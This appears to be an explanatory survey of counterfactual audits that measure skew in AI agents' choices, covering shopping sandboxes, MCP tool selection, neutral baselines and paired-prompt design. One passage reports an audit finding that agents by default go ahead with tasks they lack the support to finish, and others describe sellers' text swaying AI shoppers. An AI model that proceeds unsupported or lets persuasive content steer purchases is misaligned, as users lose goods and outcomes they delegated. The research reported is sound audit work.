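# Counterfactual Audits of AI Agents' Choices: How Systematic Skew Is Measured and Traced

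## Delegated choices and the idea of a counterfactual audit

A counterfactual audit of an AI agent is an experiment in which researchers give the agent the same task many times, change a detail that ought to make no difference, and compare its choices. These agents are programs built around a large language model that can answer questions and also take actions, such as putting goods in a shopping cart, installing software or booking a hotel. People describe these tasks in a few words, which leaves many choices to the agent. An audit looks for skew in those choices, meaning that the agent consistently favors something, such as one brand or whatever is at the top of the page, when nothing in the request calls for it.

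For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES. In one example, the store shows an agent eight office lamps from Amazon listings, arranged in two rows of four. The agent is told to buy one good office lamp and that the shopper has no particular requirements. The instruction specifies the type of product and the quantity, but not how much to spend, which brand to trust, or whether a slightly better rating outweighs a much larger number of reviews. All eight lamps satisfy the instruction, so the choice among them is the agent's.

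A job like this is a delegated task, which a user hands to an agent with an instruction that leaves at least one choice open. The eight lamps are the choice set, the options the agent can pick from in one decision. Sometimes the agent has to recall the options itself, as when a programmer tells a coding agent to "add a database" without listing any.

In the same store, Allouah and colleagues also asked for a pink stapler, or for a fitness watch within a budget of $25, when exactly one product on the page qualified. GPT-4.1 never failed these tests, while Claude Sonnet 4 failed 3.8 percent of the time when the instruction named a color. One run is enough to catch an error like buying a gray stapler, but no single lamp purchase is a mistake, so skew in the lamp choices can only show up across many purchases.

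An agent could also ask the user instead of choosing. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and context together do not determine a single intended sequence of actions, and recommends that the agent then seek clarification or hold off. This is sensible when the user has an intention that the agent cannot see, but many people buying a lamp have no specific one in mind and delegate the purchase to avoid thinking about it. Developers influence when the agent asks. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, advises them to tell the model which ambiguities should trigger a question, and its sample policy requires confirmation before any purchase.

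### How an agent arrives at a choice

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. For the Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model computes a score for each possible next token based on all the text so far, converts the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw one token at random. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

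An agent's input includes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes the user's request and usually comes from the developer. Its wording can determine whether the agent makes a choice that can be studied. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), an audit of sixteen models on delegated purchases, used a system prompt stating that the user had delegated the purchase, did not want unnecessary interruptions, and would regard a recommendation alone as unfinished work. When the wording asked only for a suggestion, the agents stopped at recommending, so the audit could not observe the behavior under study.

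The agent receives the system prompt, the request, and then the material it has to work on, which in ACES is a screenshot of the store page. The model writes out its reasons and then produces a tool call, a piece of structured output that the surrounding software carries out as an action. In ACES the model calls a function named `add_to_cart`, and the software records which lamp the call specified. Allouah and colleagues left out product-detail pages and kept navigation to a minimum so that a failure to scroll or click would not be mistaken for a preference. The drawback is that the agent never does the browsing a real purchase might involve.

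How much chance enters depends on a setting called temperature. If token *i* has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the standard formula for the probability of drawing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose only two tokens are in play and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model draws the better-scoring token about 73 percent of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99 percent of the time. As T approaches zero the leading token wins always. The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026), a teaching page, shows one model's answers to a request for an unconventional cat name. Even at 0.2, three runs gave three differently worded answers, although every one of them proposed some form of Sir Whiskerflame.

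The model writes its reasons before it buys a lamp, so an early random draw that starts the comparison with price instead of ratings can change which lamp it buys. A lamp's choice probability for an exact input is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end with that lamp in the cart. The auditor can't observe this probability directly because each run yields only one draw from the distribution. Instead, the auditor estimates it by repeating the run and dividing the number of times the model buys the lamp by the number of runs.

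Allouah and colleagues did this 1,000 times for each product category, shuffling the products' positions each time. Among the fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45 percent of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25 percent. Someone who ran each model only once could have seen all three buy the Fitbit, or none of them. Whether 45 percent amounts to skew depends on the neutral baseline, which is the distribution of choices used for comparison.

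### Running the decision again

Suppose the agent buys the lamp in the top left corner of the page. It may have chosen the lamp for its position, or equally for its price, title or reviews, and the auditor cannot tell which from the log of that one run. The agent's stated reasons do not settle the matter either, because they are part of the same sampled output as the purchase. The auditor wants to answer a counterfactual question: which lamp would the agent have bought if this one had been elsewhere on the page and everything else had stayed the same?

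*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) states the general form of this question for agents. Given an episode that has already happened under one prompt, the task is to estimate the report that the user would have received, under the same conditions, had the prompt been another. For a particular past run this is difficult, because the random draws behind it were among the conditions. Most audits ask for less. They compare the choice probability under the altered input with the choice probability under the original, and treat the difference as the effect of the alteration:

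effect on a lamp = P(lamp | altered input) − P(lamp | original input)

The subtraction isolates the effect of one detail only if no other detail changes systematically with it. If the lamp moves to another corner and its price changes too, the difference mixes both effects. Auditors therefore either hold everything else fixed or randomly assign the version of each detail that a run receives. Under random assignment, the other details still vary, but not systematically with the one under study, so their influence evens out over many runs. Randomized medical trials use the same method to compare treatments across patients.

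In one ACES experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 act as a seller's adviser and rewrite a lamp's title using only the lamp's real features. They then ran the buying agent 200 times with each title, using the same shuffled layouts and keeping the lamp's price and reviews unchanged. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the new title raised the lamp's share of purchases by 16.3 percentage points. This was one of the larger effects. In three quarters of the combinations of product category and buying model, rewriting the title made no statistically significant difference.

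The method is also used outside shopping. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) presents a "matched counterfactual audit" of whether agents can tell when they lack the support to carry out a task, and reports that by default they went ahead too readily.

### The résumé experiments

Social scientists ran such comparisons on employers long before AI agents existed. British researchers had sent invented applications to employers since at least 1970 to see how minority applicants fared. In the United States, the better-known method was to send pairs of trained auditors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to the same interviews. Those studies were limited because no two people match in everything an employer might notice, the auditors knew the study's purpose and could change their behavior to suit it, and the expense kept samples small.

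Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead of human testers. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. Each employer typically received four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively African American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They drew the names from Massachusetts birth records. They also asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that respondents did not read as expected.

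Each employer received four different résumés, since identical copies would have given the experiment away. The comparison is fair because names were assigned at random, so the same résumé went out sometimes under a White name and sometimes under an African American one. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African American names 6.45 percent. White names therefore received about 50 percent more callbacks, a gap of 3.20 percentage points, which is roughly what eight additional years of work experience would have added.

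The skew appeared in the totals across employers but was hardly visible at any single one. About 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Some 8.4 percent of employers favored the White applicants, and 3.5 percent favored the African American ones. A rejected applicant, or even a suspicious investigator looking at one firm, would have had little evidence of bias.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that they measured callbacks rather than job offers, that some employers may not have noticed the names, and that people with distinctive names do not represent all African Americans. They randomized names, not race. Audits of agents have the same limit, since the auditor changes a cue in the input and measures the response to that cue.

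### What is easier with agents, and what is harder

An employer who receives the same résumé twice under different names will notice, but an agent that starts each run with an empty context has no record of earlier runs. An auditor can therefore submit the same page a thousand times, or a thousand times with one word changed. The auditor can also control the whole input. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not know who else had applied for a job or what mood the personnel manager was in, whereas researchers using a sandbox such as ACES specify every product on the page.

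Randomness, however, makes an agent's choices harder to audit. Human employers are inconsistent too, but an agent's variation comes partly from a setting, temperature, that vendors have been removing from outsiders' control. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accepts a temperature, and OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many vendors' models, warns that a request containing one will succeed but the value will have no effect. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. An auditor who sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable answers therefore sees no error message and may mistake sampled answers for fixed ones. By contrast, users in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, got an error stating that only the default value of 1 was available.

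Developers also have less control over the output than before. They could once force many models to answer with a tool call, which guaranteed a purchase in every run. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that Claude Opus 5.5 rejects such requests. Some runs may therefore end in a question or advice, and an auditor who discards them studies only the cases in which the agent bought something.

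The model being audited can also change during a study, so a result is hard to check later without the exact model name and date. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash while Allouah and colleagues were writing up their results. When they gave the new version the same lamps to choose from, its most frequent purchase changed from a lamp by TORCHSTAR to one by SUNMORY. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. When they repeated their main experiments in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 gave statistically indistinguishable results, but Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row of the page more strongly than before. Some model names are aliases. According to OpenAI, `gpt-5.6` routes requests to a model called `gpt-5.6-sol`.

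A model acquires its habits in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and in the fine-tuning that follows. Outside auditors generally have no access to the data used in these stages, so an audit can show that an agent favors a particular lamp without showing where that preference came from.

Researchers apply this logic in four main ways. With paired prompts, they write two versions of a task that differ in a single attribute, such as a brand name, and compare the agent's decisions. They reorder the options to measure how much an option's success depends on its place in the list or on the page. They vary the persona, meaning the facts about the user that the agent is given or can infer, to see whether the agent chooses differently for different people who make the same request. With large-scale sampling, they pose many open-ended tasks of the same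 kind, often without listing any options, and tally what the agent chooses.

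## What counts as a neutral choice

An auditor can call an agent's choices skewed only after naming a neutral baseline to compare them with. In the ACES store, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45 percent of its runs. If the page showed eight watches, as it did lamps, an even split would give each watch 12.5 percent, and the Fitbit's share would look far too high. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25 percent of the time, so compared with them the excess is only about 20 percentage points. If the Fitbit held half the market for such watches, 45 percent would be slightly low. If the shopper had asked for a Fitbit and the page showed only one, anything under 100 percent would be a failure.

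Auditors can choose among five baselines for a neutral choice: equal shares among interchangeable options, the options' real market shares, the choices of comparison models, the choices of people given the same options, and whatever the user's stated goal implies. The choice of baseline can change the direction of a measured skew as well as its size.

### Measuring the distance from a baseline

Total variation distance puts a single number on the gap between an agent's choices and a baseline. If the agent chooses option *i* with share pᵢ and the baseline gives that option the share qᵢ, the distance is

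TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The formula halves the sum because every choice one option gains is one that another loses, and the sum counts both. The result is the share of choices that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match.

Suppose an agent can get a weather forecast from any of five tools, whose market shares are 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. Over many runs, the agent chooses them 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0 percent of the time.

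| Tool | Agent's choices (%) | Equal shares (%) | Gap | Market shares (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |

The agent's distance from equal shares is half of 80 points, or 0.40. Its distance from market shares is half of 20 points, or 0.10. An auditor using equal shares would therefore report that two in five choices are out of place, while one using market shares would report one in ten.

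The distance does not show which options gain. An agent with the opposite habits, choosing tool E 60 percent of the time and tool A never, is also 0.40 from equal shares. Its distance from market shares is 0.65, because it sends most of its requests to a tool that few others use. The largest possible distance from equal shares grows with the number of options, so scores from choice sets of different sizes are hard to compare. An agent that always makes the same choice scores 0.50 with two options, 0.80 with five and 0.90 with ten.

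### Equal shares

If several options would serve the user equally well, a neutral agent would have no reason to prefer any of them and would choose each equally often. A consistent lean must then come from something irrelevant to the user, such as a familiar name or a place at the top of the list. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses equal shares as the baseline for tools that do the same job. This baseline requires no sales data or human participants, and an agent that followed it would serve its user as well as one that favored a particular option.

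The argument holds only if the options are interchangeable, which is difficult to arrange. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, used pairs of products with identical prices, ratings, review counts and specifications, and with descriptions of similar length that were meant to be neutral. A language model checked the headphone descriptions for nine kinds of persuasion, including urgency and appeals to authority, but it passed a sentence with a sustainability message that turned out to command a price premium. An auditor who treated those products as interchangeable would have reported that the agent favored one for no reason, when it was responding to a difference in the text.

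Equal shares also depend on how the auditor counts the options. If one seller lists the same lamp under three names and a competitor lists an identical lamp once, the first seller gets three quarters of the sales when shares are equal per listing, but half when they are equal per seller.

When the options are opposite actions, treating an even split as neutral is a convention. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) examines whether models lean toward buying or selling investments, and defines neutrality as equal numbers of buy and sell decisions when the evidence is balanced. It cautions that this target is not universal, since the right preference may depend on the investor's mandate and on market conditions. Adjusting one model, Qwen3-8B, to meet this definition changed 29.6 percent of its decisions.

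The main objection to equal shares is that options usually differ in quality. If one lamp on the page is good and seven are poor, an agent that spread its purchases evenly would buy a poor lamp for seven out of eight shoppers.

### Market shares

Buyers do not choose all products equally often, and a market-share baseline takes their past purchases as the norm. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) compared AI recommendations with company size in five industries. The study asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro 250 questions, such as which company in a category is most trusted, five times each. It then counted how often the answers named each of ten brands per industry and compared the counts with the brands' annual revenue or the nearest comparable figure.

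Żatuchin measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all brands have the same share and approaches 1 when one brand has everything. Among business software brands, the coefficient was 0.19 for recommendations and 0.81 for company size. Recommendations were also less concentrated than company size in consulting (0.23 versus 0.45) and in the other three industries. Larger brands still tended to appear more often, with a rank correlation of 0.635 across the 47 brands that had a size figure. The systems therefore favored large companies relative to equal shares, but small companies relative to revenue.

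Part of this contrast comes from what the study counted. An answer can name several brands, so the totals are more even than they would be if each answer were a single purchase. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, also chose the brands by hand, and the size figures mix audited revenue with estimates. Any auditor who uses market shares faces similar decisions about which country, year and product line to count.

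Even accurate market shares would be an awkward norm. Sales reflect advertising, long contracts and habit as well as quality. A new product starts with almost no sales, so an agent that bought it even occasionally would appear skewed in its favor. Market totals also combine buyers with different needs. If 60 percent of the pet food sold in a country is for dogs, an agent that ignored its instructions and bought dog food 60 percent of the time would match the market but buy the wrong food for many users. Market shares make more sense as a baseline for an agent's choices across a population of users than for its answer to one request.

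### The choices of other models

Many models share some skews because their training data contains more text about popular products. An auditor who suspects that one model favors a particular option can subtract the shared skew by using other models as the baseline. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether coding models favor their own providers' services, since popularity and documentation could lead any model to the same service.

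The subtraction also removes any skew that the models share. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products. One product was from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, review count and ingredients. The three models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The skew is therefore zero when any two models are the baseline for the third, but 0.90, the maximum for ten options, when the baseline is an equal share for each product.

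The result also depends on which models are used for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the Fitbit by 20 points relative to the other two models, while GPT-4.1 leaned away from it by 10 relative to the average of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither figure shows how often a neutral agent would buy the Fitbit.

### The choices of people

An agent acts on behalf of a person, so it seems natural to compare its choices with those people would make. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents and human participants the same shopping decisions. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts each web page and edits it before the agent reads it. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and must add the best product to the cart. In the main experiments, it has no information about the shopper's preferences.

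The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten short messages, such as a claim that the product is a best seller. In each trial they added a message to one of the two pages or to neither. That makes 1,500 combinations, which they ran under three conditions:

- In the original condition, the two products came from the same category, with ratings at most 10 points apart on a 100-point scale and prices at most 50 percent apart.
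- With matched ratings, the researchers selected new pairs whose ratings were identical, while prices could still differ by up to 50 percent.
- With matched ratings and prices, they kept those pairs and used the software to make the prices equal too.

The study included 17 models and over 80,000 trials. For the human baseline, 30 participants recruited online made 50 choices each, covering each of the 1,500 combinations in the original condition once. The table shows the estimated increase, in percentage points, in a product's chance of being chosen when it had the higher rating or the lower price.

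| Chooser | Higher rating, original pairs | Lower price, original pairs | Lower price, matched ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested |

Most models followed ratings first and turned to price when the ratings were equal. GPT-4.1 Nano instead nearly always bought the product it had viewed first. When the researchers also matched prices, the originally cheaper products lost their advantage, so the agents had been responding to price rather than to some other feature of those products. The added messages raised a product's chance of being chosen by 9.9 percentage points among people and by 37.2 with Claude Sonnet 4 in the original condition. Cherep and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that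 agents are "strongly biased choosers" and often several times as susceptible as humans.

For price, this conclusion goes further than the evidence. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest effect, 93.2 points, which means it bought the cheaper of two equally rated products roughly 97 times in 100. Many shoppers would want that, since they have little reason to pay up to 50 percent more for a product with the same rating, but the paper calls it a bias. The human figure of 9.4 points comes from the original condition, in which ratings differed. Nobody knows how people would have chosen with matched ratings, and they might also have chosen by price. In the original condition, the effect was 30.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 9.4 for people, and the human effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

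Averaging across people can also hide strong preferences. If half the participants always bought the cheaper product and the other half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though every participant followed a rigid rule. The human result pools thirty people whose tastes may cancel out, while a model's result comes from a single chooser. An analyst could check for this by estimating the effects separately for each participant.

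A follow-up experiment that varied the size of the price gap provides better evidence of a flaw. Agents were more likely to buy a product once it was clearly cheaper, but further price cuts made little difference. The products in each pair were different, such as two models of headphones, so a shopper might reasonably ignore a tiny saving and care about a large one. An agent that responds to both in much the same way is not weighing the saving against the differences between the products.

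Human choices are also a questionable standard because people make mistakes. The added messages swayed the human participants more than they swayed nine of the 17 models, so an agent that matched people would reproduce that error. Some users delegate a purchase because they hope the agent will choose better than they would.

### What the user asked for

When a request is specific, the user's stated goal can determine the neutral choice. If only one product on the page qualifies, as in tests with one right answer, the baseline is choosing that product 100 percent of the time. An open-ended request can still rule out any option that is worse than another in some respect that matters to the user and better in none. If two staplers differ only in price, the neutral choice is always the cheaper one, not an even split. When the options each have some advantage, the request doesn't determine the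 choice, and the auditor needs another baseline.

The ABxLab products fall into that second group. They had equal ratings but were not equivalent, and "best" could mean the best value or the highest quality regardless of price. Llama 4 Maverick's 93 points therefore show how the model interprets an ambiguous word, and whether that interpretation is a fault depends on what the shopper wants.

One sentence about the shopper can remove much of the ambiguity. Cherep and colleagues told six of the models, for example, that the user was on a tight budget, or that the user would pay more for a better product. The stated preference then dominated the models' decisions, and other factors had much less influence. This can itself be a skew, since a person on a tight budget may still want a product that works.

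An agent can follow a request exactly and still buy something the user regrets. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against equating the product a model selects with the benefit its user receives. It describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 human participants, in which conversational persuasion led far more people to choose sponsored e-books than search placement did. The researchers also offered participants a choice between keeping the book and taking one dollar, and found no significant decline on that measure, so the large shift in choices came without a measurable loss to the participants.

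### Harm to users and harm to sellers

Suppose two sellers offer the same lamp at the same price, with the same delivery time, and an agent always buys from the first. The user loses nothing, but the second seller gets no sales from the agent and may go out of business if millions of people use it. The agent is neutral when judged by the user's goal, but its distance from equal shares is 0.50, the maximum for two options. The auditor therefore has to decide whose interests the audit should protect.

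The case for protecting the seller closely parallels one in the debate about hiring software. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes Creel and Hellman's argument that when many employers use the same algorithm, it is unfair for the same people to be rejected everywhere, even if the algorithm is accurate overall. In later work, Creel proposes that firms add some randomness to their decisions, a remedy similar to giving sellers equal shares.

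Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If two firms use the same ranking of three candidates, one firm hires the top candidate and the other hires the runner-up. One candidate is left without a job, as would also happen if the firms used different rankings, and randomizing only changes which candidate that is.

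This reply is weaker for products. A candidate who takes a job leaves the pool, which gives the runner-up a chance, but a seller who can restock a lamp can fill every order, leaving none for the second seller. Hedden and Raghavan do accept a different objection, that a single algorithm tends to favor known quantities over more uncertain candidates. The same could happen in a store. If agents never buy from a new seller, it collects no reviews, and the harm eventually extends to users, who may miss a better product.

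Popular products pose a harder problem, because agents may choose them because they are better. The models in Chu and Hou's experiment recommended real skincare brands over invented ones with identical specifications. Shoppers cannot judge a moisturizer before using it, so a brand's reputation is useful information, and a careful person might have made the same choice. Chu and Hou acknowledge that the brand effect they measured includes everything the models learned about a brand in training, from its product range to consumer sentiment. The models also preferred real brands of USB-C cables and AA batteries, whose specifications are easier to compare, but a buyer may have reason to trust a known battery maker too.

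Chu and Hou also gave an invented brand better specifications to measure how strongly the models preferred the real one. When the invented brand was clearly better in a direct comparison, the models still chose the real one only about 3 percent of the time. When only the ratings differed, the invented brand needed an advantage of about 0.075 stars to win half the comparisons, an estimate interpolated between the tested values. They conclude that brand works as a tiebreaker. If so, the preference does little harm to users, even though sellers of unknown brands lose whenever the products are otherwise equal.

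The models differed widely, which the pooled estimate does not show. With the smallest rating advantage tested, the invented brand won 92 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, 83 percent with Gemini 3 Flash and 22 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's figure leveled off at 42.5 percent, so a better rating alone never won the invented brand half of its comparisons. Claude may have been right to favor an established reputation over a slightly higher rating, or it may have passed over better products. To tell which, an auditor would need evidence of quality from outside the model and the product page, such as laboratory tests or return rates, and this cannot exist for an invented brand.

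## Paired prompts that change one attribute

An auditor might use a paired prompt to test the effect of a brand name, showing a shopping agent the same two lamps twice and changing only which lamp carries the name. If the agent buys whichever lamp carries the name, the name is influencing the choice.

A result like this is evidence of skew only under three conditions:

- The edit changes the named attribute and nothing else about the option.
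- The attribute is irrelevant to the user's request.
- Everything else that the agent sees is the same in both versions.

Auditors can break these conditions by accident. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clinical agent's decisions change with the patient's description. In an early design, they added "with limited English proficiency" to some descriptions and nothing to the others, so the edit changed the length of the text as well as the patient's English. They corrected this by giving every patient either "full English" or "limited English". In a pilot run, the model declined one prompt for the reference patient, and the team reissued it with an explanation that the cases were synthetic. The other patients' prompts lacked this explanation, so any difference at that step could have come from the explanation instead of the patient's description.

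Checking that the attribute is irrelevant is harder, because relevance depends on what an agent can reasonably infer from it. A single word caused this problem in an experiment on how agents choose software tools.

### How agents choose among tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets an AI application use tools from outside developers, such as one that sends email or looks up the weather. Developers offer their tools through servers. The application gets a list of tools from each connected server and passes the lists to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in its inputs, and the application runs it. For each tool, the model receives four pieces of metadata but not the code: the server's name, the tool's name, a description, and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts, such as `to`, `subject` and `body`.

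Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the metadata of 367,174 tools and found that those with the same job often differ mainly in their schemas. The 169 email tools named `send_email` had 78 different sets of inputs. The researchers then tested whether such details affect an agent's choice, using five models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The five tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, reporting an issue with a software project on GitHub, and creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into such a project). Another model wrote 50 requests for each task, and the researchers checked that none named a tool or server.

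In each trial, the model received one request and a list of two, three or five tools that differed in only one of the four metadata fields. The tools needed distinct names, so each server name also ended in a random pair of letters. Across trials, each tool had each version of the field and each position on the list equally often. With two tools, a model that ignored the field would therefore choose each version about half the time. The researchers recorded which tool the model called but did not run it, so speed and reliability could not affect the results.

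Changes to the parameter schema affected choices the most. Li and colleagues estimated the effects with a conditional logit, a statistical model that separates the influence of a field from the influence of a tool's place on the list. For lists of three tools, their estimates imply that the median schema edit made the favored tool about 46 times as likely to be chosen as a competitor in the same place. The median server-name edit made it about four times as likely. Both medians include only effects that were statistically distinguishable from zero. Tool names rarely mattered, with only 6 of 29 estimates distinguishable from zero.

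Models generally preferred tools with several separate inputs to tools that grouped everything into one. In the GitHub issue task, they chose a tool with four separate inputs in 93 to 100 percent of trials. Choosing evenly among the three tools would have produced 33 or 67 percent, depending on whether one or two of them had separate inputs. However, the grouped version also gave the model less information about what the tool needed, because it accepted any content and did not list the four fields.

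The preference was less consistent in the ordering task, which is a cleaner test because both versions listed the same three fields. With two tools, GPT-5.4 mini chose the separate inputs 97 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 76 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 44 percent. With three tools, DeepSeek V4 Pro had no clear preference.

Models also chose a tool more often when a longer description explained its inputs, with 21 of 30 estimates positive and distinguishable from zero. These edits also added information, such as the fact that the email tool's `recipient_id` field takes an email address. The effect depended on the other tools' descriptions as well. With three email tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash strongly favored a longer description when only one tool had it, but favored the short description when two tools had the longer one. An auditor who tested only one of these lists would have reported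 a general preference that the other list contradicts.

### A field name that may be informative

The main email comparison changed the names of two inputs at once, so Li and colleagues ran further comparisons that changed one at a time. The five models chose the renamed tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials when `to` became `recipient_id`, but in 35 to 51 percent when it became `receiver`. None of the requests contained the word "receiver", so the models could still choose the tool often when the input's new name shared no word with the request.

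Avoiding the tool with `recipient_id` may be reasonable, although it looks like a bias against an unfamiliar label. The requests gave an email address, and an ID is often an internal number, so the name may correctly indicate that the tool needs something else. A person with only an email address would also prefer a field labeled "to". In that case, the attribute is relevant to the request.

Li and colleagues tested this by giving the matching fields in both tools the same written description. The models had chosen the tool with `to` in 90 to 99 percent of trials, and this fell to 50 to 60 percent after the change. The models had therefore been responding mostly to what the name implied about the input, and the name itself had little effect on their choices once the description specified the input.

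A reasonable inference can still lead to a bad choice. In another comparison, the user asked to copy someone in on an email, and only one of the two email tools had an optional `cc` field. When the tools were otherwise alike, all five models chose the tool with `cc` every time. When that tool also used `recipient_id`, with no description to explain it, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53 to 67 percent of trials. In the rest, they avoided a possible mismatch with `recipient_id` by choosing a tool that could not copy anyone in.

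Li and colleagues also edited the request instead of the tools. They wrote 25 pairs of pull requests that differed only in how they identified the project. One version named the owner and repository separately, such as `cedar-labs` and `web-dashboard`, and the other gave a single path, `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. Some tools had separate `owner` and `repo` inputs, while others had a single `repository` input.

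The table shows how many times as likely each model was to choose a tool with separate inputs as a tool with a single input, with list position held constant. Each figure is the exponential of the study's coefficient for lists of three tools.

| Model | Request names owner and repository separately | Request gives one path |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 240 | 16 |
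| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 420 | 0.36 |

When the request gave a single path, the preference for separate inputs weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus. The models were therefore partly choosing the tool whose inputs matched the form of the information they had. But four models still preferred separate inputs when given a path. This remaining preference is a better candidate for skew, because both tools can do the job and splitting a path at the slash is trivial.

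### When only the names differ

In the ordering task with two tools, all five models chose the first tool on the list in 92 to 100 percent of trials when the tools differed only in their server name or tool name. The models chose each version of the name about half the time only because each was listed first in half the trials. If the researchers had always listed the less common name second, the results would have appeared to show a nearly total aversion to it.

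Balancing the order prevents that false finding, but it can't reveal a preference too weak to overcome position. A model that always takes the first tool will produce an even split between two names whether it is indifferent to them or slightly prefers one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no effect of the server name when it chose between two email tools, but with five tools, the more common server name made a tool nearly four times as likely to be chosen. The name `receiver` may likewise have been slightly unattractive, even though it did not override position in most trials.

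Changing one field at a time can isolate that field's effect, but it also creates near-ties that give position more influence than it might have in practice. Such near-ties may be uncommon in real lists, where competing tools differ in many ways. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on the email task in which two tools differed in all four fields at once, and they tested every combination of versions and positions. The parameter schema had a larger effect than position in the four models that gave precise estimates.

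### Information hidden in an edit

The trouble with `recipient_id` illustrates a general objection to paired prompts. A prompt leaves many details unstated, and editing one stated detail can change what the model infers about the unstated ones. For example, a brand name can imply quality, as it may have done for the skincare products.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show that changing only the price in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about unstated details. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a grocery customer and offered it 40 products at prices from zero to twice the regular price. In one experiment, the model had to fill in details that the prompt left blank. Its figures for what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost, and how many days remained before the product expired all rose with the stated price.

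In another experiment, the model decided whether to buy a product. Its purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas those of 991 human participants fell as the price rose. A high price would deter the model less if it assumed that competitors' prices were high too. The experiments don't prove that this assumption caused the unusual pattern, because the model filled in missing details and made its purchase decisions in response to separate prompts.

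The problem can be written as a formula. Let *a* be the attribute that the auditor edits and *u* an unstated detail, such as a competitor's price. The probability of a purchase is then

P(purchase | a) = Σᵤ P(purchase | a, u) × P(u | a)

The auditor wants to measure how the first factor on the right changes with *a*, but the edit can also change the second factor, which describes what the model assumes about *u*. Random assignment solves this problem for human participants because their habits and circumstances exist before the experiment, but it doesn't solve it for a simulated customer, whose circumstances the model generates from a prompt that already includes the price.

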